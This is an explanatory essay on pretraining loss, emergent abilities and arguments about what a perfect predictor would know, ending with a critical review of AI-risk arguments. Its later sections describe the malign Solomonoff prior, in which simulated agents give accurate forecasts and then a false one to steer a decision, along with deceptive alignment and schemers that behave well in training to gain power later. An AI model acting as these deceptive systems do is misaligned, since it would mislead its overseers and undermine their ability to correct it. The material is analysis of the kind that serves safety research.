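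In the last phase, the predictions of larger models became similar again faster. The smallest models' predictions differed about as much at the end of training as at the start, although these models had the most text per parameter. So even a small model trained for a very long time does not converge to one set of predictions.

Models agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start, when their predictions were all nearly uniform. Fehlauer and colleagues tested only 4,662 tokens of English text, and the learning rate was still warming up during the early phases, which may have affected the timing of those phases. The effect of model size suggests that today's much larger models agree better, but the experiment can't show whether they agree on rare tokens.

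### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

Users care more about tasks than about single tokens, and some abilities appear only when the average loss is fairly low. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. On eight, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU's exam questions, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems), all three models scored no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2 nats, after which their scores began to rise.

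Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden jumps like this come mostly from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the probability of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 per cent to 35 per cent, with most of the gain at the end. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a smooth change in an underlying score can look like a jump when a test reports only whether the score exceeds a pass mark.

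Du and colleagues tested this explanation on MMLU and C-Eval by measuring the probability the model gave to the correct option. That probability also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. They also measured the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, which improved earlier. But on four-option questions, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so the score can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without any progress on the task.

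This is a good answer for the multiple-choice tests. But the threshold on GSM8K could still come from the scoring, because a model must produce a whole solution and Du and colleagues reported only whether the final answer was right.

An ability can jump even when it is measured on a continuous scale. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested how much better Pythia models predict a random sequence when it appears a second time. The advantage was 0.022 nats after 1.07 billion training tokens and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint tested. An attention pattern that copying relies on had begun to form before the jump. In four of five sets of models, this pattern gave an earlier warning than the best possible threshold on the average loss.

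Researchers also disagree about whether such thresholds make abilities predictable. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites the work of Du and colleagues as evidence that they do, but Du and colleagues conclude that nobody can foresee such an ability by extrapolating from models above the threshold. The two claims are compatible, because a known threshold helps predict when the next model will cross it but does not help predict abilities that no model has yet shown. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an analysis in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks scaled reliably, and notes that better metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

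The 2.2-nat figure doesn't apply to other text or tokenisers. The Pythia models reached losses below 1.9 nats on their training data, but even the largest scored no better than chance on MMLU.

Du and colleagues also assume that once the loss is below the threshold, performance only improves as the loss falls further. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Jiaxin Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports clear exceptions. In one test, the prompt contains a few sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by a sum whose answer is not 4. The open model OLMo3-32B got 81 per cent of the final sums right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout training.

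The swings also appeared in the probabilities of the answers, so a scoring threshold didn't cause them. A single further training step barely changed the results, and averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model has learned both to continue the sequence and to do the sum, and that recent training text affects which one it does. Prompts like these are very rare in ordinary text, so even a complete reversal adds almost nothing to the average loss.

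Wen and colleagues argue that undertraining can't be the cause, because their models were trained on 9 to 90 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. But this ratio shows only that the data term is small on average, and errors in rare contexts can still be large.

### Coverage and post-training

The swings may matter for post-training. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training in mathematics to two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. The better one, from 4.5 trillion tokens, then scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while the other, from 4.9 trillion, scored 29.8 per cent. The earlier checkpoint also led to better results than the final one. The researchers chose the pair for its contrast and tested only a few neighbouring checkpoints, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

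Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why average loss can be a poor guide to such results. Many post-training methods have the model attempt a task several times and then reward or keep the best attempt, so they work only if good answers turn up among the attempts. The relevant measure is therefore how often the model gives an answer far too little probability:

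$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat{\pi}(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a response from the source of the training text, and π and π̂ are the probabilities that the source and the model give y. Cov_N is the share of the source's responses for which π/π̂ is at least N, so lower is better. The divergence is the average logarithm of π/π̂, so a few enormous ratios can make it high even when Cov_N is low.

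Chen and colleagues prove that for any N of at least e,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\text{divergence over the whole response}}{\log(N/e)}$$

A low enough divergence therefore guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee soon becomes useless as responses get longer. At 0.157 nats per token, a ten-token response has a divergence of 1.57 nats. Guaranteeing that the model neglects at most a tenth of the source's responses then requires an N of about 18 million. For 1,000-token responses, it requires an N of about 10⁶⁸².

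Actual coverage can be far better than this. Suppose an event occurs once in 1,000 cases and the training data contain 500 cases. The event has a 61 per cent chance of never appearing in the data. If it doesn't appear, a model that matches the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. But the model misses only one response in 1,000, so post-training would work almost as well as with a perfect model unless the task depends on that event.

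Divergence and coverage can even move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues trained models to find paths through graphs, a task for which they knew the true probabilities. Divergence kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was less likely to find a correct answer in several attempts than one they chose for its coverage. In runs with longer responses, the final divergence was higher but coverage was about the same.

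They prove that a model fitted to enough data can have good coverage even when its divergence is large, and that its coverage need not get worse as responses get longer. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the source exactly, which is doubtful for real text. Their results for single-pass training apply only to a simplified linear model. In that model, ordinary gradient steps can give poor coverage of long responses, and rescaling the gradients removes the dependence on length.

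For ordinary text, where the true probabilities are unknown, Chen and colleagues propose choosing among checkpoints with a tournament. For each pair, the developer counts the held-out responses that one checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability as the other. The developer picks the checkpoint that does best in its worst pairing. The comparisons also identify particular responses that a checkpoint gives too little probability. Like the comparison of seeds, this method misses anything that all the checkpoints get wrong.

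The link between coverage and success is less well understood for reinforcement learning than for choosing the best of several attempts. The theory also assumes that the training text contains good answers to the task at a reasonable rate.

### How much error fits in a small gap

The largest share of contexts that a type of error can affect is the average gap divided by the divergence the error causes in each one. The table lists this share for Chinchilla's average gap of 0.157 nats. The first three rows cover contexts where only two tokens are possible and the model swaps their probabilities, and the last two cover contexts where only one token is possible.

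| Error | Divergence where it occurs (nats) | Largest possible share of contexts | Added loss if it affects 1 in 10,000 contexts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% swapped | 0.08 | All | 0.00001 |
| 90% and 10% swapped | 1.76 | 8.9% | 0.0002 |
| 99% and 1% swapped | 4.50 | 3.5% | 0.0005 |
| Uniform guess among 50,257 tokens | 10.8 | 1.5% | 0.0011 |
| Right token given one chance in a billion | 20.7 | 0.8% | 0.0021 |

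A small gap therefore rules out severe errors in a large part of the text, but it doesn't rule out mild errors throughout. Chinchilla can't be guessing blindly at 5 per cent of the tokens that a perfect predictor would be certain of. Even with a gap of 0.22 nats, the top of the earlier range, the limit would be 2 per cent.

A model could make any error in the table in one context out of 10,000. The largest would add about 0.002 nats to the average loss, less than a tenth of the standard error of E. A developer who needs the model to be right in those contexts has to test them separately, with enough examples to measure the loss there.

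## Testing arguments about what a perfect predictor would know

A language model can be badly wrong in one context out of 10,000 with hardly any effect on its average loss. Several well-known arguments about AI concern what a predictor would have to know if it were never wrong, meaning that it gave every next token its true conditional probability. These arguments are relevant because training pushes models towards that ideal, but there is no sign that any language model has reached it. Four questions help us judge how much of such an argument applies to a real model.

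1. Which limit does the argument assume? A "fully trained" model may have a flat loss curve, the lowest loss for its size, the lowest loss obtainable from a fixed text, or the irreducible loss. Only the last of these amounts to perfect prediction.
2. Is the conclusion about average text or about particular inputs? A low average loss is good evidence about common text, but it guarantees almost nothing about a rare input.
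3. Does the conclusion survive a small gap? A model 0.1 nats per token above the floor can still write grammatical English. A model that gets one digit of a password wrong has not found the password.
4. Have finite models done anything like it? If they have, the argument may not need the limit at all.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues against the view, held by many people, that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) One of his examples uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any input into a string of digits and that nobody knows how to reverse. A person can easily write a hash followed by its input, by picking the input, computing the hash and printing the hash first. A model that reads the hash and has to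 predict the input must reverse the function. Similarly, if a list gives the product of two large primes and then the primes, the model must factor the product to predict them.

Ordinary text has less extreme cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the researchers may have been unable to foresee. An author can spend days on a page, while the model has to predict each word in a single run through its layers. Human mistakes are also hard to predict, since knowing which mistake a particular person is about to make takes more than being prone to the same mistakes. Yudkowsky concludes that nothing in the task limits the intelligence it demands to that of the people who wrote the text.

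Suppose the input in the hash example is eight random letters and digits, which gives 62⁸ possibilities, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. A model that knows the format but can't undo the hash has a loss of 33 nats on the input. A perfect predictor has a loss of practically zero, because the hash determines the input. If the training text has one such pair of hash and input per million tokens, the ability to undo hashes would lower the average loss by 0.000033 nats per token. That is about a thousandth of the standard error of E in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

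This shortfall might not appear as reducible loss in a scaling law. Chinchilla performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. There are more candidate inputs than that, so it can't search through them all in a single step. If no model of practical size could undo the function, all of them would have the same 33-nat loss, and the fit would include it in E, so a model could reach the fitted irreducible loss without undoing any of the hashes.

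Training would also have trouble finding the method even if the network were large enough to implement it. A good hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that a half-right method of undoing it predicts no better than guessing. Training works through small adjustments that each lower the loss a little, but no adjustment lowers the loss here until the whole method is in place. Factoring is easier to learn gradually because a model can start with small numbers, and once the product and one prime have appeared in the text, finding the other prime takes only a division.

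The examples show that the objective has no ceiling at human level, because there is text on which better-than-human prediction would lower the loss. This is true without any of the four limits, and whatever the size of a model's gap. But the examples don't show that a trained model has learned to do everything the objective rewards. That would include predicting particular, very rare inputs, and a model can have a tiny gap without having learned to predict hashes.

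Yudkowsky's position is closer to the modest conclusion than some of his phrasing suggests. He writes that GPT's task is harder than being an actual human and calls this a mathematical truth. In the discussion under *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, a reader objects that this compares near-perfect performance at one task with ordinary performance at another. The reader adds that people predict things too, and that predicting everything that will reach a person's eyes also has no upper limit on skill. Yudkowsky agrees that the human task, done perfectly, would be no easier, and says he was only answering the claim that imitation can't produce abilities humans lack. His post also says that GPT-4 was "still not as smart as a human in many ways".

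Another reader there objects, more practically, that near-perfect prediction may be out of reach for any network of realistic size trained on a realistic amount of text, so we can learn little about models that people can build by discussing what it would require. The reply is that a model doesn't have to undo hashes to be more capable than people, or to be dangerous. Both points seem right. Perfect prediction still shows the direction in which training pushes a model, and training keeps pushing that way when the model predicts as well as people do.

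We can't tell from the limit which improvements come first. Learning something lowers the average loss by roughly how often it comes up times how much it lowers the loss each time. If commas are 5 per cent of tokens, predicting them 0.01 nats better lowers the average loss by 0.0005 nats, fifteen times as much as undoing all the hashes. A model can move towards the limit through a great many improvements like this one.

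### Unfinished models that predict better than people

The fourth question has a direct answer, because people have competed with language models at predicting text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read random web passages one token at a time and guess what came next. Over 18,530 guesses, their average accuracy was 29 per cent. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent on the same data. Every participant did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with about a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, finished between 26 and 32 per cent.

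Guessing the likeliest token is not quite what the models trained for, so the researchers also tried to estimate people's loss. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word. Instead, 54 people saw two candidate tokens and stated how likely each was to be the real one. For a context c and true next token y, a person's probability h follows from such ratios:

$$h(y\mid c)=\left(\sum_{x}\frac{h(x\mid c)}{h(y\mid c)}\right)^{-1}$$

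The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and Shlegeris and colleagues approximated it with a few candidates drawn from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. People scored worse than GPT-2 small. This experiment is the weaker of the two because it used only 120 contexts, some players found the scoring hard to understand, and people who are bad at stating probabilities look worse at predicting text than they are.

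The accuracy test has a weakness too. Models split text into tokens in ways that look odd to a reader. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably, but they could not tell how much of the change came from removing the odd splits and how much from removing rare names, which models predict better. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly suggests that models may do better because of stored general knowledge, and adds that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

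None of the models in the comparison was near convergence in the demanding senses. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, GPT-3's loss is about 7 per cent above the lowest a model of its size could reach. Its reducible loss is about 0.19 nats, mostly because it was trained on too little text. For a model the size of GPT-Neo-125M, the size term alone is about 0.74 nats. That model is far from perfect prediction, but it still beat everyone who played. People are much further from perfect prediction than the models are, so calling a model "unconverged" doesn't show whether it is weak by human standards.

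Winning at this game also doesn't make a model better than people at anything else. GPT-2 predicted text better than its human competitors but wrote much worse. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue a text, while a predictor has to weigh all of them and account for features that no reader would notice.

Language models' lead over people in prediction has since grown large enough to make them less useful for studying how people read. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies that use language models to explain how long people take to read each word. As models became better predictors, their probabilities at first matched reading times more closely. Past a certain accuracy the match got worse, because the models assigned high probabilities to words that readers did not find predictable.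 Oh and Linzen attribute this partly to how much text the models are trained on and how much of it they retain. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model gives "Tupelo" a much higher probability than most readers would. The models also have an exact record of the passage so far, so when a long stretch of text is repeated, they can assign its words a probability close to one, which people can't do.

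Models that are better at prediction can also be closer to people on some measures. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) finds that larger models in the Pythia family better match the answers people give when asked to complete a sentence. Completions measure which words come to mind, while reading times measure how much a word slows a reader down, so a model can get better at matching completions while getting worse at predicting reading times.

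### Running the predictor forward

Comments under Yudkowsky's post also quote a more ambitious argument from an essay that describes language models as simulators. The strongest version of the argument starts from the premise that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. A developer can generate text by repeatedly drawing a token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the passage. If every token's probability is right, the generated passages have exactly the same statistics as real text.

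To achieve that for a conversation between two chemists, the model would have to track what each of them knows and wants, and what happens in the flask. The essay therefore compares the model to the laws of physics, and the chemists to things that happen under those laws. So no single writer's ability limits what the model can learn. From many texts, it can learn "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", which includes connections that no one author has made.

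This argument does require the fourth limit, because a model that had reached the best loss obtainable from a fixed text would still reproduce the chance patterns in that text, like the predictor that learned from seven heads in ten tosses. The limit must also hold for every passage that anyone might ask the model to continue, including passages unlike any in the training text, because the argument's conclusion covers them all.

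A small gap does different damage here than in the hash example. The model draws each token in a context that it partly wrote itself, so an early error becomes part of the evidence for everything after it. A reader in the same discussion uses this to defend an argument by Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks. In its simplest form, if each token has a probability e of taking the text off course and the model never recovers, the chance that T tokens stay on course is

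$$(1-e)^T$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 tokens, the chance of having made no errors is 37 per cent after 1,000 tokens and 0.005 per cent after 10,000. The reader's example is an early version of ChatGPT that wrote, during a chess game, that a queen had been captured when it had not. The model then treated the statement as true and made nonsensical moves.

The formula assumes that no error is ever put right. Suppose instead that text which has gone off course returns with probability r at each token. Over a long passage the share of text that is off course then settles at

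$$\frac{e}{e+r}$$

With the same error rate and a recovery rate of one in 20, that figure is only 2 per cent, however long the passage. The result depends heavily on the recovery rate, which average loss on human-written text doesn't measure because most of that text contains few errors of the kind a model makes. Other readers made this point without the algebra, observing that people also make slips while working, notice them and carry on.

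Finite models partly support the simulator argument. They continue many kinds of text convincingly, and an average gap of a fraction of a nat is compatible with that. But the swings that Wen and colleagues saw on unusual sums count against the argument. So do the differences that Fehlauer and colleagues found in how separately trained copies of small models predict rare tokens. If each copy had recovered the process behind the text, their predictions would match.

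### Perfect prediction is not omniscience

Another objection applies even to a model that gives every token its true conditional probability. Such a model would capture the statistics of text, but these often don't determine what caused the text.

Suppose a large body of reports records whether people drank wine and whether they lived to 85. Half of them drank wine, and 60 per cent of the drinkers reached 85, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Wine may lengthen life, or it may do nothing and rich people may simply be able to afford both wine and good doctors. Both explanations can produce these reports, and a perfect predictor of further reports needs only the two percentages. But if doctors gave wine to people chosen at random, 60 per cent of them would reach 85 under the first explanation and 50 per cent under the second. More reports of the same kind could not settle which explanation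 is right, so even the best possible reasoner would have to divide its belief between them.

A perfect predictor might also have the true answer to a question and not output it. In English text from 1840, the words "Cholera is caused by" would often be followed by something about bad air. A perfect predictor of that text has to produce that answer as often as the text does, even if the death records of the time held enough evidence to implicate the water. Improving a model's predictions of the text would therefore bring the rate at which it repeats the error closer to the rate in the text. Similarly, if nobody has solved a problem, the most likely continuation of a question about it is a statement that it is unsolved.

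Yudkowsky's example of made-up words has a related problem. He imagines someone reciting nonsense and a mind so powerful that it gives the next word, "mongo", a probability of 20 per cent, perhaps after reading the speaker's entire social media history. A language model has only the preceding text. If many different words could follow that text, the true conditional probability of "mongo" may be one in a million, and a perfect predictor would assign it that probability.

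The objection refutes the idea that prediction leads to omniscience, but it gives no reason to think a predictor's knowledge must stop at human level. Written text reports many experiments, including randomised trials of the kind that would settle the question about wine, so causes remain open mainly where nobody has done or reported the right test. Combining what many people wrote could also yield knowledge that no single person has.

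### Asking for text from invented situations

If a predictor has learned how the world gives rise to text, a user might be able to choose which part of the world it describes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a plan for getting useful work from advanced models. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will record. The camera stands for the whole process that turns events into web pages and then into training text. The prompt is an observation, from which the model infers which states of the world would probably have led to it. The model then predicts what the camera would record next.

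A perfect predictor could be given a note that a researcher has started a project, followed by the heading of a report dated a year later. To predict the report, it would have to work out what happened in between, and its user could then read the results of a year's research without anyone having done it. Hubinger and colleagues' main example is AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. They want the model to predict what careful human researchers would write about it.

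Their plan assumes, in addition to low loss, that the model generalises as a predictor of the world would. They write that a model known only to have trained on prediction could do anything on inputs unlike its training text. They expect even a good predictor to represent distant events in less detail than an author's immediate surroundings, because distant events matter less for predicting the next token.

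The argument depends almost entirely on that extra assumption, because the training loss constrains a model least in invented situations. Errors in very rare contexts hardly affect the average gap, and errors in contexts that never come up don't affect it at all. Even the fourth limit doesn't help, because two models could both predict all existing text perfectly and still differ entirely on what a report dated 2050 would contain.

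Small errors also matter more when the condition is improbable. Suppose one document in a billion contains a real solution to a famous problem, while one in a million falsely claims to. Given a document that claims a solution, a perfect predictor would continue with a real one about 0.1 per cent of the time. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding further observations, such as signed endorsements from experts. If the endorsements are 100 times as likely to accompany a real solution as a false claim, the perfect predictor's figure rises to 9 per cent. But a model that overestimated the frequency of real solutions tenfold would put it at 50 per cent. During training, that error would add about seven billionths of a nat per document to the model's loss.

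What a model infers from a condition also depends on what else it has learned. In one of the paper's examples, the condition is that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that had learned little about him might infer that he was going home to his family, while one that had learned he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. The two models may predict ordinary text almost equally well, but they would describe very different worlds under this condition.

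Their experiments with finite models date from the GPT-3.5 period, so they are dated now, but they show how hard these arguments are to test. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When they put the name of a real research organisation, ARC, in front of the title, it wrote the opening of a report that claimed to have one. Adding the name changed the kind of document the model predicted, so that part of the plan clearly works, but nobody could tell from the text whether the model was now making its best attempt at a solution. Another version of the model often judged news articles genuine when they were dated 2022 or earlier and fake when the same articles had later dates, though it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it when dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

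All these models had also been fine-tuned, so they are imperfect evidence about pure predictors. Hubinger and colleagues propose two changes to pretraining that might help. Developers could train on documents in order of date, so that the model always predicts text later than any it has read, or attach a reliable date and web address to each document so that users can specify both. Either change would give the model practice at something closer to the task. But training in date order would mostly give it practice at very short steps into the future, and predicting a year of unseen research requires a much longer one.

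The more accurately a model infers where a text came from, the harder it is to prompt that model with an unlikely story about the text's origin. It may treat an odd document as a prompt somebody wrote to test it, or attribute the document to a different author than the user had in mind. An exceptionally strong game of chess, for example, was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. Similarly, if a user asks for research better than people are likely to produce, the model may predict what another AI would write. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about the case where that AI has goals of its own.

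## Testing arguments about the goals a perfect predictor would have

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a predictor might imitate an AI that has goals. Another worry is that the predictor itself has goals, so that something inside it chooses outputs for their consequences and predicts accurately only as a means to its goals. Several arguments for this conclusion start from what kind of system would do best on the training objective. The four questions from the last section apply to these arguments too. But the loss depends only on the probabilities a model gives, so two models that give the same probabilities have the same loss, whatever happens inside them. An argument from low loss to goals therefore needs a second premise about which of the many low-loss systems training will find.

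### An ideal predictor built from programs

The most abstract of these arguments concerns a predictor that nobody could build. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by considering every computer program that might have produced it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes his starting probabilities, the Solomonoff or universal prior, as

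$$M(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here x is a string of bits, U is a fixed general-purpose computer, and the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x. The length of p in bits is ℓ(p), so a program 10 bits shorter counts about 1,000 times as much. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added to the end.

After the sequence 01010101, most of the weight is on short programs, such as one that repeats 01 forever. A program that prints 01010101 and then only zeros fits the sequence so far just as well, but it gets less weight because it needs extra instructions for the switch.

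*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that the predictor becomes accurate after enough observations from any source whose probabilities a program can compute. If that program is K bits long, the predictor's total loss exceeds the loss from using the source's true probabilities by at most about K bits, however long the sequence. For a 1,000-byte program, the excess is at most about 8,000 bits, or 5,545 nats, which averages less than six billionths of a nat per prediction over a trillion predictions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a similar limit on the number of wrong predictions for sequences with no randomness.

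No computer can carry out the full calculation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that no AI system could use the prior, and adds that its weights depend on which computer U one picks.

### Agents inside short programs

In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this prior may be "malign". Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains the argument with the example of a predictor that has to forecast what a certain person will type. One program for this computes our universe from its beginning and then reads off the typing. The laws of physics may be short to describe, but specifying how to find that person in the universe takes a long description.

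A program's weight depends only on its length, not on its running time, so the sum includes programs that compute entire universes with different laws, in some of which intelligent life evolves. Mark Xu uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, as a rough guide to how long such programs are. He estimates that its rules, a starting pattern and a way of reading bits from the grid might take 16 bytes, and that a universe with intelligent life would likely take 10 to 1,000 bytes.

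The inhabitants might work out that their universe has a high weight in somebody else's predictions. If they could control the bits that the program reads out, they could supply accurate forecasts of the person's typing for years, then a false one at a decision they wanted to influence. The program contains only the laws of a universe, and the inhabitants devise the strategy themselves, so the deception adds nothing to the program's length.

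The inhabitants also save bits by concentrating their forecasts on the cases they care about, while the honest program has to single out its person from all the others. Mark Xu guesses that the inhabitants would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about one decision in 1,000. Multiplying these fractions gives a saving of 30 to 40 bits.

Suppose the manipulated program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, so its weight starts out about 10³⁰ times as high. Each time it gives the true outcome a one-in-a-million chance, its weight falls by a factor of a million relative to a program that predicted correctly. After five such false forecasts, the two programs have about the same weight. A false forecast that nobody checks doesn't lower the manipulated program's weight.

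A commenter on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* disputes that the inhabitants can control the output. The commenter argues that they can study their own physics but can't see how the program turns events in their world into bits. If 80 instructions could each write 0, write 1 or write nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities, and guessing the right one takes 127 bits. Christiano replies that the inhabitants can ignore most of those possibilities because nobody could control the output under them, and can work on many of the others at once. He adds that a rule for reading one particular camera on Earth is also rare and complicated, so the inhabitants only have to find something easier to read than that camera.

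Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives the most helpful account of where the advantage might come from. Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Without that assumption, its observations could as easily come from a dust cloud or the inside of a star, so it is surprising that they come from a machine used for making decisions. A universe whose inhabitants simulate only decision-makers would explain this with little added complexity.

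According to Wyeth, that universe must have simple laws, and intelligent life must evolve in it fairly early. Its inhabitants must have a great deal of computing power, care very much about influencing other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who are trying the same thing. Wyeth no longer thinks the argument is obviously flawed, but he guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

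### Which steps need the ideal

The malign-prior argument applies to an ideal learner that still makes a few errors, not to a perfect predictor, because manipulation requires a wrong probability. The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur. In the example above, 5,545 nats allow about 270 predictions that give the true outcome one chance in a billion. A commenter under Wyeth's post makes the same point, that an agent inside the prior could keep its average error tiny and time its false predictions carefully.

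The step that depends most on ideal induction is the search over programs with no limit on running time. Chinchilla performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, too few to simulate a universe in which life evolves. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) finds a problem even within the theory. The prior is uncomputable, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can't simulate anyone using it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but that substitute has to return answers in reasonable time, so it would normally penalise slow programs, including those that compute universes.

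Defenders have two replies. One is that the inhabitants can predict what a process will favour without running a copy of it, just as an expert who advises a government can guess which signals make officials trust an adviser without simulating the government. The other is that theorists often study an ideal case first and then correct for the differences, as computer scientists do when they analyse an algorithm's worst-case running time. nostalgebraist answers that an idealisation has to be checked against the question at hand. Here the ideal case differs from the real one in running time, which the manipulating programs need a lot of.

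A review under Mark Xu's post argues that the problem can arise without Solomonoff induction. According to the review, it requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the AI's own observations, and enough reasoning ability for the AI to think about who might be simulating it. The AI could reason about the simulators instead of running them. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, David Matolcsi (2024) also thinks that Solomonoff induction contributes little to the argument.

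Hubinger and colleagues describe a version of the argument that could affect a finite model. A model might assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation designed to influence it. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, and a user's prompt describes a situation with a probability of one in ten billion. If the simulators would be certain to produce that situation, the simulation becomes the more likely explanation by ten to one. This limits how improbable a situation the user can safely ask about.

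These versions avoid the uncomputable search, but they lose the comparison of program lengths that led to the original argument's conclusion and made it striking. Nobody has shown that training a transformer weights its solutions in the same way. Training might still find a component that has goals and predicts well for reasons of its own, and this possibility doesn't depend on other universes.

### Good performance as a strategy

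*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for this possibility. Training searches for parameters that do well on a base objective, such as low loss. The result may be a system that itself searches among possible actions, using its own objective, called a mesa-objective. The two objectives can lead to the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. In deceptive alignment, the system does well on the base objective because training would change it if it did badly.

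"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the current parameter update, model the process that is selecting it, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Convergence is not one of the conditions. In pure next-token pretraining, the second condition looks the easiest to meet, because the text includes descriptions of how developers train models. It is not obvious what would produce the first, since the loss scores each prediction against the next token and gives no direct credit for plans that span many batches.

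In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger asked which kind of model would come out of training if several kinds behaved equally well in it, even after developers had searched hard for failures. One kind has internalised what its developers want. Another has the goal of doing whatever its developers want. The deceptive kind has some other long-term goal and behaves well because this serves that goal.

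Hubinger argues that deceptive models have an advantage if training favours simple solutions, because almost any long-term goal would do and some are very short to describe, but a disadvantage if it favours solutions that need little computation, because a deceptive model has to work out that behaving well serves its goal. This comparison assumes that training ends in the same kind of solution whatever happens along the way. Earlier in the talk, he considered training in which the order of learning matters, where much depends on whether the model understands its training before its goals have settled. He thought deception was likely under both assumptions.

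Only the argument that compares finished solutions resembles a convergence argument. It assumes that training fits the objective well enough for a general preference, such as simplicity, to determine which of the remaining solutions the model learns. Real training runs stop before that point, and models trained from different random seeds disagree about rare tokens. The argument from the order of learning doesn't rely on this assumption, so the fact that models haven't converged doesn't rebut it.

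### Slack

Incomplete optimisation leaves what Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls slack, the extent to which training allows behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward. The report is about schemers, which are roughly models that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. If a schemer would score slightly lower than another model, that is a strong reason to expect training not to produce a schemer when there is little slack, but a weak reason when there is a lot.

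A schemer has to use some of its capacity for its plan. If the plan took up 1 per cent of Chinchilla's parameters, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that losing them for prediction would raise the loss by about 0.0003 nats. The data term, the amount by which unlimited training data could still lower the loss, is 0.075 nats. On this measure, pretraining leaves room for a scheme of that size, although a model without it would still have a lower loss.

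Distance from the limit is only a rough guide to how much inefficiency training leaves in a model. Training removes some inefficiencies early in a run, long before the loss levels off, and may never remove others. How strongly it acts against a wasteful component depends on whether small changes to the parameters could remove that component and how much each change would lower the loss.

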